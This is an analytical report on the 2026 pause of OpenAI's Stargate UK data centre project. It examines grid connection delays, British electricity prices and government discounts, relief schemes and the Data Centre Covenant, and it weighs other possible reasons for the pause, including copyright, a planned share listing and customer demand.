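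In July 2026 it emerged that Nscale's Essex data centre would not have grid power in 2027 either. The company had planning permission and an agreement for a 90 MW connection, but the connection would come too late, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s flagship AI data centre can’t get the power to switch on*. Nscale began talks with Bloom Energy, a Californian firm whose fuel cells make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Data Centre Review's *Nscale’s £2bn Essex data centre hit by grid delays* (2026) describes the fuel cells as a stopgap until the permanent connection was ready.

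The wait looked much longer two months later, when the Guardian reported on 24 September that UK Power Networks had warned Nscale the capacity might not be available until the 2030s. According to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026), drawing that 90 MW continuously would use as much electricity in a year as about 315,000 typical homes.

UK Power Networks would not discuss the site with The Register, a technology news outlet, but said that many data centers "can connect to our distribution network" and are waiting for work on the national transmission network, which it does not own. Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026) reproduces the statement. If this happened at Loughton, the local lines could have served the site, and the delay was on the transmission network, where neither Nscale nor UK Power Networks,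 the company it had applied to, could fix it.

The Telegraph reported Microsoft's withdrawal on 18 October. Microsoft did not mention power to Network World, saying only that the decision "relates to a single site" and that it remained committed to its partnership with Nscale (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Nscale came closer to giving a reason, saying that "this unfortunate London-wide grid issue" had no effect on its other contracts and that it would keep the project and look for other sources of power.

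Microsoft's motive therefore has to be inferred, but the evidence for it is strong. Microsoft agreed to the project in 2025, when British electricity was already among the most expensive in Europe, and left within weeks of the warning about the 2030s. The war had raised electricity prices in the meantime, so price may have played some part, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason because there was no electricity to buy.

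Other data center projects have had trouble like Nscale's at Loughton. Some British projects face waits of close to a decade, The Next Web reports. Worldwide, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that a shortage of power or equipment, or local opposition, could delay 30 to 50 percent of the data center capacity due in 2026 (Pratty, 2026, *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays*).

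### What a year's delay costs

The cost of waiting depends mostly on what the developer has already bought. The table uses the 8,000-chip site from the earlier cost model, whose electricity costs about £20 million a year more in Britain than in the US.

| What the developer owns when the wait begins | Cost of a one-year wait (£ million) | Equivalent in years of the price premium |
|---|---|---|
| A site and a place in the queue | 4 | 0.2 |
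| A finished building | 19 | 1 |
| A building and chips, with their cost spread over five years | 141 | 7 |
| A building and chips that lose 30 percent of their value in the first year | 204 | 10 |

The top row comes from Ofgem's model of a 100 MW building. The project is worth £210 million to its owner today if the building connects in 2029, and £163 million if it connects in 2032. Each year of waiting costs about £16 million, or £4 million for a 24 MW site. The value falls by 8 percent a year because investors want a return of about 11 percent, while Ofgem assumes that rents rise only 2 percent a year, with inflation.

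The second and third rows use the yearly payments from the cost model, £19 million for the building and £122 million for the chips and servers. The owner has to make these payments whether or not the computers are running. The last row assumes that the equipment loses value faster at first, instead of evenly over its life. Chips, servers and networking that cost £509 million would lose 30 percent of their value, or £153 million, in their first year, and interest at 6.4 percent would add £33 million. The 30 percent is an assumption, but a reasonable one because Nvidia brings out a much better chip every year or two.

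An operator whose chips sit in a warehouse for a year loses £141 million, more than the roughly £100 million it would pay in extra British electricity costs over the chips' five-year life. For Loughton's 23,040 chips, an idle year would cost about £406 million. A company with chips waiting for power should therefore accept almost any plausible electricity price to get connected sooner.

Most companies avoid that position, since they can order the chips later or send them to another site. Waiting to buy can even help, because the same money then buys a better chip. Nscale seems to have made that choice when it moved Loughton's opening to early 2027. The operator may still owe its customer compensation. Pratty notes that contracts sometimes require this when a data center company misses an agreed date.

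A long wait for a grid connection reduces a project's value even if the developer has bought nothing. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, a project that was due to open in 2027 but connects in 2032 loses about a third of its value. The model does not include the loss of the project's customer, who will probably have gone elsewhere by then.

OpenAI had no chips, building or signed lease at Cobalt Park, so a delay there would have cost it little, mainly the profit on British customers it could not yet serve. But it would have paid the price premium every year through its rent. Price can matter more than delay to a tenant that has not committed itself, whereas delay matters more to Nscale once it has ordered the chips.

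### Is it faster elsewhere?

Waiting times are much harder to compare than prices, because they depend on the site, its size and how much of the promised power the developer needs on the first day.

OpenAI's first Stargate campus, at Abilene, Texas, is the best-known example of a fast build. Construction began in June 2024, and the first computers were running by September 2025. The developers combined a grid connection with plans for a gas power plant of about 360 MW on the site. A newcomer is unlikely to match that timetable because the queue for grid connections in Texas is now so long. By the end of 2025, large users had asked the state's grid operator for more than 200 GW, over twice its record peak demand, although the queue includes speculative requests.

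Low electricity prices don't guarantee a quick grid connection. Electricity costs much less in Virginia than in Britain, but it attracted so many data centers that the power lines ran short of capacity. Dominion Energy, the main utility in the northern part of the state, warned in 2024 that new data centers above 100 MW might wait up to seven years, which is not far from the wait at Loughton.

Northern Norway still has spare power. Nscale's campus at Narvik has a planned capacity of 230 MW (Quartz, 2026), nearly five times that of Loughton's first stage. When the partners announced it in July 2025, they aimed to install 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. That target is weaker evidence than a working data center would be, and Norway also has a connection queue. Still, Nscale could plan a larger site at Narvik than the London grid would have allowed for years.

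American developers also avoid the queue by making their own electricity. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI used mobile gas turbines to start up a large data center in Memphis, Tennessee, before the grid could supply it fully. It installed the first 100,000 chips in 122 days. Neighbors and environmental groups objected to the pollution and the lack of permits. The method is harder to copy now because demand from developers has left manufacturers of the largest turbines with years of orders to fill.

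More than 100 British projects were also considering gas generation in July, according to The Next Web, though that does not mean they will build it. The law firm BCLP says uncertainty about grid connection dates has made developers willing to consider such alternatives.

Generating power on site changes the price as well as the wait. At the end of August 2026, the gas and carbon needed to generate a MWh of electricity cost about £130. A 50 MW data center would have paid about £243 per MWh from the grid, because the grid price includes network charges and levies that power generated and used on site mostly avoids. That leaves about £113 per MWh to pay for the generators, their upkeep and the delivery of the gas, so on-site power in Britain might cost the same as grid power or less. However, small generators can be less efficient than the plants on which the £130 figure is based, and a site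 that keeps a grid connection as a backup still pays some of the fixed charges. The owner would also be fully exposed to the next rise in gas prices.

### Did Stargate UK face a delay?

No public document shows what grid connection, if any, Nscale had secured for Stargate UK at Cobalt Park. The known details of the site suggest different answers for the 8,000 chips and the 31,000.

The existing 35 MW data center at Cobalt Park could have supplied the first 8,000 chips if enough of its capacity was free, though the partners never said they would rent space there. But NVIDIA expected the chips to be operating by 2026, and nobody had applied for planning permission for a new building by July 2026. Either the first phase depended on an existing building that already had power, in which case there was no long wait for it, or the partners never had a realistic schedule.

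The grid problem that Nscale described at Loughton was "London-wide", so it may not extend to Cobalt Park, which is about 400 kilometers from London. Pratty blamed the grid for the delay at Loughton and, in the same article, gave high energy costs as OpenAI's reason for suspending the project in the North East. This is only weak evidence that the two delays had different causes, because she was repeating OpenAI's stated reason.

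All 31,000 chips would have drawn about 94 MW with cooling, nearly three times the capacity of the existing data center. That would have required a large new connection, which can take years of grid reinforcement.

Cobalt Park's place in an AI Growth Zone is some evidence that the region would have enough power, but not that the site would get it in time. Applicants had to show access to at least 500 MW in their region by 2030, according to a request for information that NESO received in August 2025. They could do so with a letter from NESO confirming a secured connection or allocated capacity. If the North East's application met this test, the region expected far more power than Stargate UK would have used. But the zone also includes Blackstone's much larger project at Blyth, and a regional total doesn't guarantee any power for Cobalt Park. Power that arrived in 2030 would also have been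 too late for a tenant that wanted it in 2027.

A delay could therefore have limited Stargate UK's growth, but it is a poor explanation for why OpenAI stopped before renting any chips.

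## What government has offered on price and connections

When OpenAI paused Stargate UK, the government had promised data centers in the North East a discount of up to £14 per MWh from April 2027. The promise was not legally binding, and it was still a proposal in December 2026. With the full discount, a site for the first 8,000 chips would have paid about £170 per MWh instead of £184, still more than three times the American price. So the third premise of the energy argument, that this project would have paid Britain's high price, is close to correct.

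### Constraint costs

The discount exists because Scotland has many wind farms and few people, and the power lines to England cannot always carry the surplus power south. When the lines are full, NESO pays some wind farms to switch off and pays power stations on the other side of the bottleneck to replace their output. Consumers cover these payments, called constraint costs, through the balancing charge on their bills.

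Suppose, using invented figures, that Scottish wind farms can produce 9,000 MW on a windy night. Scotland uses 3,000 MW and the lines south can carry 5,000 MW, which leaves 1,000 MW that can't be used or sent south. The wind farms have already sold that power, and they keep the money from the sale. NESO also pays them £60 for each MWh they do not generate, to replace the subsidy they lose by switching off. It then pays gas plants in England £110 per MWh to make up the shortfall. Together, these payments cost £170,000 for the hour.

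A 500 MW data center in Scotland would use half of the stranded power, so NESO would have to switch off only 500 MW of wind and the cost would fall to £85,000. Each MWh the data center used in that hour would save other consumers £170. On a calm night, when the lines have spare capacity, it would save them nothing.

Scottish Construction Now's *Scotland’s AI data centres to get cheaper electricity under UK plans* puts constraint payments at £1.2 billion for 2025 up to November and gives a forecast of £3 billion by 2030.

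### The AI Growth Zone discount

In *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology offered data centers in the zones a discount on electricity from April 2027, "subject to legislative timetables". The discount would be up to £24 per MWh in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East, with a review in 2030. It would be an exemption from part of what data centers pay into the electricity system. The discount presumably varies by region because extra demand would relieve the grid more in some places than in others.

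These figures are maximums. *Once shaken, now stirred* (2025), by the law firm CMS, notes that the discount is supposed to be "commensurate" with the savings on constraint costs, up to the cap for each area. The department also quotes its rates for a 500 MW data center, about twenty times the size of Stargate UK's first phase, and it is unclear whether a small site would get as much per MWh.

Progress toward a law has been slow. In January 2026, Shanks (2026), in *Renewable Energy*, called the AI Growth Zone Energy Support Scheme "proposed". On 20 April, answering an MP's question about OpenAI's decision, Shanks was still promising only a consultation, according to Parallel Parliament. A week later, Shanks (2026), in *Energy*, said the Department for Business and Trade "will consult" on the options. On 6 December, less than four months before the discount was due to begin, the Scottish Greens'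 *Labour government must rethink "shameful" discounts for data centres bills* (2026) still described it as a proposal by ministers.

The government says the package could save a 500 MW data center up to £80 million a year. At full load, such a site would use 4.38 million MWh a year, and a discount of £24 per MWh would save it £105 million. To get £80 million, officials must have assumed that it would use about 3.33 million MWh, a load factor of 76 percent. That is sensible, and close to the 80 percent used earlier for the 17 MW example. The £80 million applies only to Scotland, and the same data center in the North East would save about £47 million.

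### What £14 would save Stargate UK

The first 8,000 chips and their cooling would use about 152,000 MWh a year, so the full discount would save £2.1 million a year. For all 31,000 chips, it would save £8.2 million a year.

| Price after the full £14 discount | Gap before (£/MWh) | Gap after (£/MWh) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with the average American utility | 133 | 119 | 11% |
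| Compared with Finland | 106 | 92 | 13% |
| Compared with Sweden | 80 | 66 | 18% |

The Nordic shares are probably too high, because they rest on small-business prices.

The discount takes a little over 1 percent off the estimated £169 million total annual cost of running 8,000 chips in Britain, and reduces the premium over America from about 14 percent to 12 percent. By August 2026, the war on Iran had raised the site's delivered price by more than four times the discount.

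The discount's timing reduces its value further. Chips installed in 2026 would have run on full-price electricity until April 2027. The 2030 review would come about three years after the discount began, but the cost model is based on chips lasting five years. If ministers ended the scheme then, it would have saved the first phase about £6 million in total, compared with roughly £100 million in extra electricity costs over the chips' life.

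### Who pays for the discount?

The Scottish Greens call it "shameful" to cut bills for technology companies when, by their account, household energy bills will rise by 26 percent in January. They say a 500 MW site would get £80 million off a yearly bill of about £900 million. The £900 million looks too high. At £184 per MWh and the load factor behind the official savings figure, the bill would be closer to £600 million, so the discount would be about 13 percent, more generous than the 9 percent the party's figures imply.

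The Greens also say that if all the hyperscale data centers proposed in Scotland were already running, they would have added £317 to household energy bills there. That estimate concerns the data centers' demand, not the discount, and assumes that developers build everything they have proposed. If a single 500 MW site received £80 million and saved the grid nothing, the cost would be just under £3 for each of Britain's roughly 28 million households. For the first phase of Stargate UK, it would be about 8p per household.

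The government says the discount only returns money that the data center has saved the electricity system. According to *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, the scheme's design means "no additional cost for other electricity billpayers". This is possible in principle. In the Scottish example, the data center saves the system £170 for each MWh it uses when the lines are full, and receives a £24 discount on every MWh it uses throughout the year. The savings cover the discount if the lines are full for at least 14 percent of the year. With a £14 discount and the same saving per MWh, 8 percent is enough.

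But ministers have been less categorical elsewhere. In a written answer of 21 November 2025, Shanks promised cost controls to "minimise the risk" that a gap between the discount and the savings would end up on consumer bills. One does not minimise a risk that the design has already removed. A gap could open in several ways:

- New power lines will reduce constraint costs, and with them the savings that fund the discount. This may be why the government wants a review in 2030.
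- The first data center in a region uses the most troublesome surplus, and each later one saves less.
- A developer that would have built in Scotland anyway gets paid for savings that consumers would have received for free.

The second of these could become serious. *'Completely lacking in teeth'*, an article in The Ecologist (Alexander, 2026), reports that developers have planned or announced at least 6 GW of data centers in Scotland. If all of them were built in zones and received £24 per MWh at 76 percent load, the discount would cost about £960 million a year, or four-fifths of the constraint payments reported for most of 2025. The data centers could not save that much, because on calm nights they would draw on the same gas plants as everyone else. A scheme that limited the discount to the savings would have to pay them far less than £24 per MWh.

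A better argument for the government's side is that a data center also helps pay for the rest of the system. The Renewables Obligation and the transmission network cost roughly the same whether or not Stargate UK exists, so another large customer leaves less for everyone else to pay. Even with £14 off, the first phase would contribute about £80 per MWh in policy and network charges, or around £12 million a year. The industry made a similar case to the Environmental Audit Committee in June. However, new demand can also push up wholesale prices and require new lines, and those costs are harder to attribute to any one site.

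On balance, the objection is weak for a project as small as Stargate UK and much stronger for a large Scottish cluster. It also poses a political risk to anyone relying on the discount. Shanks has warned that public support could fade if people see data centers as another burden on the power system, according to CIBSE Journal's *UK government urges strategic siting of AI data centres*. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026) criticizes the government for pushing ahead with the zones without national public consultation. A developer signing a ten-year lease must consider whether a future minister will still want to defend the payments.

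### The zonal pricing that Britain rejected

A more radical reform, zonal pricing, would have made electricity cheaper for everyone in the north. It would have split Britain into areas with separate wholesale prices, much as in Norway and Sweden. On the windy night in the example, Scottish generators would have to compete to supply the 8,000 MW that Scotland could use or send south. The Scottish price would fall toward zero, while gas plants would still set the price in England. NESO would not need to pay wind farms to switch off, because they could not have sold power that the grid could not deliver.

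Supporters, most prominently the supplier Octopus Energy, argued that this would draw factories and data centers to the north and cut waste. Many wind developers opposed it. A Scottish wind farm would have earned least when it produced most, so investors would have demanded a higher return to build one, and consumers would eventually have paid for that through subsidies. Households in southern England would also have paid more than those in Scotland for the same electricity.

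In July 2025 the government decided to keep a single national electricity price rather than adopt zonal pricing. It was planning a major expansion of wind power by 2030 and did not want years of uncertainty about what that power would sell for. It chose to influence where new power plants are built through a national plan and network charges that vary by location. The Growth Zone discount, announced four months later, gives a few large users part of the incentive that zonal pricing would have given to all large users.

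Nobody can know what a northern data center would have paid, because the government never defined the zones. Sweden is a rough guide, since wholesale power in its far north cost about half as much in 2024 as in its far south. If Scotland's wholesale price had been half the British price of £72 per MWh, a large data center there would have saved £36 per MWh and paid about £148.

The North East of England would have gained less, because it lies south of the congested lines across the Scottish border. Scaling the saving by the government's own caps (£14 against £24) gives a rough guess of about £21, which would have put the price at Cobalt Park at around £163. Whatever the exact saving, zonal pricing would have changed only the wholesale part of the bill, and policy costs and network charges would have kept the total at about three times the American price. Zonal pricing would also have taken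 years to introduce, too late for chips due in 2026.

### Relief that factories get and data centers do not

Britain gives some businesses far more help than it has offered data centers. The British Industry Supercharger exempts some heavy electricity users from the main policy levies and refunds most of their network charges. On 1 April 2026, eight days before OpenAI's statement, the refund rose from 60 to 90 percent for about 500 businesses in sectors including steel, cement, glass and chemicals, according to the UK government's *Government cuts electricity bill for 10000 manufacturers in boost for UK competitiveness* (2026).

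Data centers don't qualify for the scheme. If a 50 MW site did, it would avoid about £61 per MWh in levies and get back about £30 per MWh of its transmission and balancing charges, saving about £90 in total. This estimate seems about right, because the same site would have paid £95 per MWh with the old 60 percent refund and no Climate Change Levy, close to the £93 that the government says steelmakers with relief paid in 2025.

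The newer and broader British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme will exempt manufacturers from the Renewables Obligation and Feed-in Tariffs from April 2027, and from the Capacity Market from October 2027. The government values these exemptions at £35 to £40 per MWh. The scheme should cover over 10,000 businesses, which would also receive a one-off payment in April 2027 that in effect backdates the support by a year, according to CMS's *British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme (BICS) update published* (2026).

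Data centers do not qualify for this either. The government decides eligibility using official codes for manufacturing activities and a test of how much electricity those activities use. One response to the decision, reproduced in WiredGov's *UK Government publishes its response to the British Industrial Competitiveness Scheme Consultation*, objects that this "cherry-picking approach" leaves out digital infrastructure and calls for lower levies for everyone instead.

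| Scheme | Worth (£/MWh) | Open to Stargate UK? | Yearly saving on 8,000 chips (£ million) | Share of American gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth Zone discount, North East | up to 14 | Yes, if enacted | 2.1 | 11% |
| Growth Zone discount, Scotland | up to 24 | No | 3.6 | 18% |
| Competitiveness Scheme | 35–40 | No | 5.3–6.1 | 26–30% |
| Supercharger | about 90 | No | 13.7 | 68% |

The government could therefore close about two-thirds of the gap with America if it gave data centers the same relief as steelworks. It has less reason to help data centers, because they employ few people and their operators can pay for the power if customers will cover it. A steelworks that loses money on British electricity may close, with the loss of thousands of jobs. Extending the relief would also require funding, and data centers now help to pay for the existing relief.

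### Priority for grid connections

The government has also offered the zones a shorter wait for power, which may be worth more than the discount. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* describes two ways to move them up the connection queue. Under reallocation, capacity that another project gives up is offered first to a zone project. If a speculative developer abandons 150 MW at a substation, for example, the zone gets it instead of the next project in line. Under reservation, the network holds capacity at a particular connection point until a strategic project is ready to use it.

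Projects in the zones would also get help from engineers through a new Connections Accelerator Service, and perhaps permission to build their own high-voltage lines and substations. The government estimates that the package could cut the time it takes to get power by up to five years. On the earlier figures from Ofgem's model, connecting a 24 MW site five years sooner is worth about £17 million to an owner who has not yet bought anything, which equals eight years of the £14 discount.

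Most of these measures had not been implemented when OpenAI paused. *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), the UK government's consultation on priority for strategic projects, had come out only in March. In June, Shanks told Parliament that the government was still "exploring" whether developers could build their own grid equipment.

Stargate UK might also have struggled to qualify for priority. The law firm Foot Anstey explains in *How the Demand Connections’ reform will impact data centre development* that the government wants to prioritise projects that are both "strategic" and "viable", and that viability depends on whether they can get planning permission and reach a final investment decision. A plan to serve public services and banks from within Britain sounds strategic, but Cobalt Park had neither a planning application nor a committed tenant. Priority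 would have helped mainly with the expansion to 31,000 chips, because the existing building might have had enough power for the first 8,000.

### The Data Centre Covenant

Andy Burnham's Labour government replaced Keir Starmer's during 2026. It kept the zones and added a wider offer, which John Healey, the Chancellor, announced in the Budget of 28 October, ten days after news broke that Microsoft had left Loughton.

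HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) lists five tests. Data centers should:

1. pay a fair share of energy costs, so that households and other businesses do not pick up the bill;
2. invest in the local community, under a plan agreed with it;
3. meet high environmental standards and report their energy and water use each year;
4. create jobs and apprenticeships, and favor British suppliers;
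5. strengthen national security.

All data centers are encouraged to meet the government's conditions, but only "strategic" ones that want its help have to. New sites should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, which means using no more than 0.3 watts on cooling and other overheads for each watt of computing. An AI data center with the average overhead in Epoch AI's model, 14 percent, would pass easily. Stargate UK would have had more difficulty with the request for a meaningful contribution to British AI hardware, because the project was built around American chips.

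In return, strategic projects get quicker access to the grid. Clark and colleagues explain that projects the government considers "exceptionally strategic" may generate their own power on site, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a connection. Alexander describes a "ministerial control centre" that would reserve connections, allocate extra capacity and speed up planning. These measures help with delays, but the first test rules out much help with price. That test is consistent with the Growth Zone discount only if the discount does no more than return savings.

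Reactions were mixed. Koopman (2026) reports in *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* that Peter Griffiths, who runs the developer Argyll, welcomed the recognition that AI depends on electricity but said the test would be how quickly it produced working infrastructure. Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* quotes lawyers who worry that unclear conditions could make investment decisions harder for developers. Kat Jones of Action to Protect Rural Scotland told The Ecologist that the Covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". Both complaints could be right, since vague conditions are hard for developers to plan around and for campaigners to enforce.

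The Treasury says Britain needs 6 GW of AI data center capacity by 2030. Clark and colleagues describe the official estimate as 6 GW of data center capacity, without limiting it to AI, and put the present total at about 2 GW. Britain has to build about 4 GW in four years if the estimate covers all data centers, or nearly 6 GW if it covers only AI. A witness told the Environmental Audit Committee in July that the country was "nowhere close" to the necessary path. Even with all 31,000 chips and their cooling, Stargate UK would have supplied only about 1.6 percent of the 6 GW.

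### What OpenAI could have relied on in April

| Measure | On 9 April 2026 | In early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| North East AI Growth Zone | Designated | Designated |
| £14 discount | Announced, awaiting consultation | Still proposed, due April 2027 |
| Supercharger | In force, data centers excluded | The same |
| Competitiveness Scheme | Planned, for manufacturers only | Due April 2027, for manufacturers only |
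| Grid priority for zones | Under consultation | Part of the Covenant's offer |
| Data Centre Covenant | Did not exist | Published, voluntary |

Even simple promises were running late. *Delivering AI Growth Zones* said that a Delivery Unit, a single point of contact for investors, would formally launch in January, but on 21 April Narayan told Parliament that the department "will set up" the unit.

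In April 2026, a careful lender relying on public information would have valued the discount at much less than £14 per MWh, because the discount had no legislation, no final design and no guarantee beyond 2030. Nscale would have had to set its rent on the assumption that Cobalt Park might pay the full price for electricity. OpenAI and Nscale may have known more from private talks with officials.

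## Whether energy costs explain the pause

Expensive electricity made Stargate UK less attractive to OpenAI, but it probably did not cause the pause by itself. British power already cost several times as much as American power when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025. Around the time it paused the British plan, OpenAI also passed up capacity in Norway and Texas, where electricity is cheap. A general change in OpenAI's spending plans fits all three decisions better, and the British plan was so tentative that it would have been easy to stop.

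### What a stated reason can mean

OpenAI said it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. This statement is compatible with three claims about energy.

| Energy costs were... | What this means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| a necessary condition | OpenAI would stay away at current British prices, even with every other problem solved | OpenAI refuses a lease although it has customers, money and a ready site |
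| the deciding factor | With cheaper power and nothing else changed, OpenAI would have rented the chips | A comparison of rents or sites in which the power price reverses the answer |
| an acceptable public account | OpenAI could say it without embarrassment, whatever its main reason | OpenAI drops similar plans where power is cheap, or never prepared to go ahead |

More than one of these can be true. A company might honestly think British power is too expensive, give that as its reason, and still have paused the project if the price had been half as high.

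Nscale's draft rents or OpenAI's comparison of sites would show whether energy was the deciding factor, but neither company has published them. That leaves indirect evidence about when OpenAI changed its mind and what it did elsewhere.

OpenAI also had motives to cite energy costs, whatever its main reason for the pause was. Admitting to a shortage of customers or money would have worried investors, and criticizing Nscale would have hurt a partner. Complaining about high power prices embarrassed only the government and might have won OpenAI a bigger discount. These motives are not evidence that OpenAI was insincere, because a company that really had a problem with power prices would have made the same complaint.

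### What changed between September and April

Britain's high electricity price cannot by itself explain why OpenAI announced the project in September and paused it in April. Several things changed between those months.

| | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale electricity (UK Steel's estimates for its members) | about £59 per MWh | about £84 per MWh |
| Growth Zone discount in the North East | none | up to £14 per MWh promised from 2027 |
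| US–UK technology deal | just announced | talks apparently frozen |
| Copyright and AI training | government favored looser rules | government had backed away |
| OpenAI's priorities | rapid expansion | coding and business customers |
| OpenAI's date for exploring the first 8,000 chips | early 2026 | passed |

The changes in energy costs were small compared with the cost of the project. The increase of £25 per MWh that followed the war on Iran would add £3.8 million a year to the electricity bill for 8,000 chips, and the promised discount would take off £2.1 million. The net increase of £1.7 million is 1 percent of the £169 million that the chips would cost to run in Britain each year.

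The war also increased the risk of further price rises. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* notes that in March the International Monetary Fund had said Britain was particularly exposed to soaring wholesale prices because it relies on gas-fired power. A tenant considering a five-year lease would care about how high the price might go, as well as the price that week. But even the August wholesale price, which nobody could have known in April, would have raised the total cost by only about 5 percent.

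Energy costs were an old problem, but they could still have become decisive when circumstances changed. In September, OpenAI may have been willing to pay 14 percent more for computing in return for the goodwill of the British government, which announced the technology deal during Donald Trump's state visit. By April that goodwill may have been worth less. A column in The National (2026) reported that Trump appeared to have frozen the talks on the deal and was unhappy about Britain's digital services tax and food safety rules. If OpenAI reasoned this way, it had known about the energy costs all along and changed its mind because of politics.

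OpenAI's own schedule may also explain the date of the pause. OpenAI had said it would explore renting the first chips during the quarter that had just ended, so it had to sign an agreement, set a new date or admit that it was doing neither.

### What OpenAI did where power is cheap

If British electricity prices decided the matter, OpenAI should have kept its plans in places with cheap power. It didn't keep all of them.

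OpenAI held talks about Narvik with Nscale, its prospective landlord in Britain, but they reached no agreement. Six days after OpenAI paused Stargate UK, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at Narvik. Electricity for that many chips would probably have cost about £75 million a year less there than in Britain.

Semafor reported that OpenAI was no longer planning to expand its main Stargate data center in Texas, and linked the British pause to a wider change in the company's investment strategy. A large Entergy Texas customer pays about £38 per MWh, a fifth of the British price. British regulation does not apply in Texas or Norway, so neither energy costs nor regulation, the two conditions OpenAI named, can explain what it did there.

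If British energy prices alone had decided the pause, OpenAI might still have missed out on Narvik for unrelated reasons, with a probability of one in four. If OpenAI was cutting back everywhere, the probability might be three in four. On those guesses, missing out on Narvik triples the odds in favor of a general cutback. Texas is further evidence of a general cutback, but it should count for less than Narvik because the same cutback could have caused both.

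There are some good replies to this argument. Microsoft may have offered Nscale a better deal at Narvik, in which case OpenAI lost the capacity instead of giving it up. OpenAI is also a large customer of Microsoft's cloud service, so some of the Narvik chips could still run OpenAI's models. And a company that decides not to expand one Texas campus may build in another state. IBTimes UK's *Residents Say OpenAI's $20B Data Centre Was Planned in Secret Meetings* (November 2026) reported that OpenAI was proposing a $20 billion data center in Effingham County, Georgia, where three residents had sued over how officials handled the plans.

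The Georgia proposal somewhat supports the energy argument, since OpenAI was again planning large projects in America while the British one remained on hold. But it is only a proposal, and an American company has many other reasons to build in America.

Nscale's choices are also mixed evidence. The Next Web reports that the company invested €695 million in Portugal to supply 66,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips to a Microsoft campus at Sines. It also reports that Nscale found better energy prices and planning conditions on the continent. Yet Nscale was also going ahead with a British project with Nvidia and the telecoms company BT to provide up to 14 MW of sovereign AI capacity at three existing BT sites.

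At Loughton's ratio of power to chips, the BT project's 14 MW would run about 6,500 chips, four-fifths of the 8,000 in Stargate UK's first phase. So the same landlord and chip designer went ahead with a sovereign project of similar size to that phase, in the same country and year. The Next Web calls the BT project a fraction of what Stargate UK had promised, which is true only of the full 31,000 chips. BT's sites already had power and buildings, which must have helped, but Cobalt Park had a working data center too. The BT project is probably the best evidence that British electricity prices did not rule out the first phase of Stargate UK.

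### Did OpenAI mean copyright?

TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* points out that OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant, and suggests the company might have been worried about copyright. The government had proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted work unless the owner objected, but reversed its position after protests from artists including Elton John and Dua Lipa.

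The Next Web later presented this suggestion as OpenAI's own, writing in July that the company had "also cited" unresolved questions about AI and copyright. The statement quoted in the same article mentions only "regulation", so the copyright explanation comes from reporters, not OpenAI.

Copyright could still explain the pause. The government's U-turn came shortly before it, so it fits the timing better than the electricity price does. But copyright matters mainly for training models, and OpenAI had presented Stargate UK as a place to run them. The legal risk of running a model in Britain had, if anything, fallen since September. In November 2025 the High Court ruled, in Getty Images' case against the AI company Stability AI, that a model which does not store copies of the works used to train it is not itself an infringing copy. Unless a higher court disagrees, a company can train a model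 abroad and run it in Britain with less risk of a copyright claim.

OpenAI might have used the project as leverage for a change in copyright law even if the law hardly affected the site. TechRadar notes that the company has publicly advocated strong regulation of AI while lobbying to weaken it. That makes the theory plausible, but no public document shows OpenAI linking Stargate UK to such a change.

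Planning rules are another possible reason for the pause. In a policy paper of November 2025, two months after the Stargate UK announcement, the UK government wrote that its ambitions for data centers were "not deliverable unless we peel back regulatory frictions". But nobody had applied for planning permission at Cobalt Park, so planners had not delayed or refused anything there.

The government's later reforms might not have helped much either. Under a draft policy it published with the October 2026 Budget, ministers would decide whether to approve data centers above 100 MW, with a presumption of consent (Alexander, 2026, *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*). With all 31,000 chips and their cooling, Stargate UK would have drawn about 94 MW, just below the threshold.

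### Saving money before a share listing

Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, at a valuation that might reach $1 trillion. A company preparing to list has good reasons to drop marginal projects, because investors will read its accounts closely and it has to disclose commitments such as long leases.

Semafor gives the most direct evidence that OpenAI was becoming more selective in April. Besides giving up the Texas expansion, the company had recently shut down its AI video app to concentrate on coding and business users, as competition from Anthropic, Google and Meta intensified. But Semafor does not mention a share listing, and the link between the listing and the pause is an inference from the dates.

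OpenAI could also have afforded Stargate UK, which was too small to make much difference to its finances. Five years' use of the first 8,000 chips would have cost roughly £850 million, and the same use of all 31,000 about £3.3 billion. The building and equipment for all 31,000 would have cost about $3.4 billion at the prices used earlier. Seven months later, OpenAI was proposing to spend six times as much in Georgia.

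OpenAI may have paused Stargate UK to simplify its business, even if it could afford the project. Managers who want to simplify a business often start with the projects that take the most attention for the least return. Stargate UK needed its own site, landlord, customers and government relations for only 8,000 chips. Energy costs could still have contributed. If OpenAI ranked its projects by expected profit, a 14 percent cost premium would have moved Stargate UK down the list.

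The change of strategy would then explain why OpenAI was cutting projects, and energy costs would help explain which one it cut. Narvik doesn't fit this explanation well, because its energy costs would have made it one of the best projects to keep.

### Were there enough customers?

OpenAI said it hoped to serve customers such as public services and banks from Britain, but it did not name any that had agreed to use Stargate UK. Its formal agreement with the government did not commit the government to using it either. OpenAI said the two sides signed the agreement in July 2025 to "explore the UK's infrastructure priorities" and speed up the adoption of AI. The government could adopt OpenAI's products without renting chips near Newcastle, and OpenAI promised in April to keep working on that adoption while the data center was paused.

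A shortage of customers would matter more than expensive power. Suppose OpenAI expected to earn £200 million a year with all 8,000 chips busy, and its costs stayed the same if some were idle. It would have to fill 85 percent of the capacity to cover its costs of £169 million at British electricity prices, but only 75 percent at American prices. If it expected to fill 80 percent, it would expect a profit at American prices and a loss at British ones. If it expected to fill half, it would expect a loss at either price.

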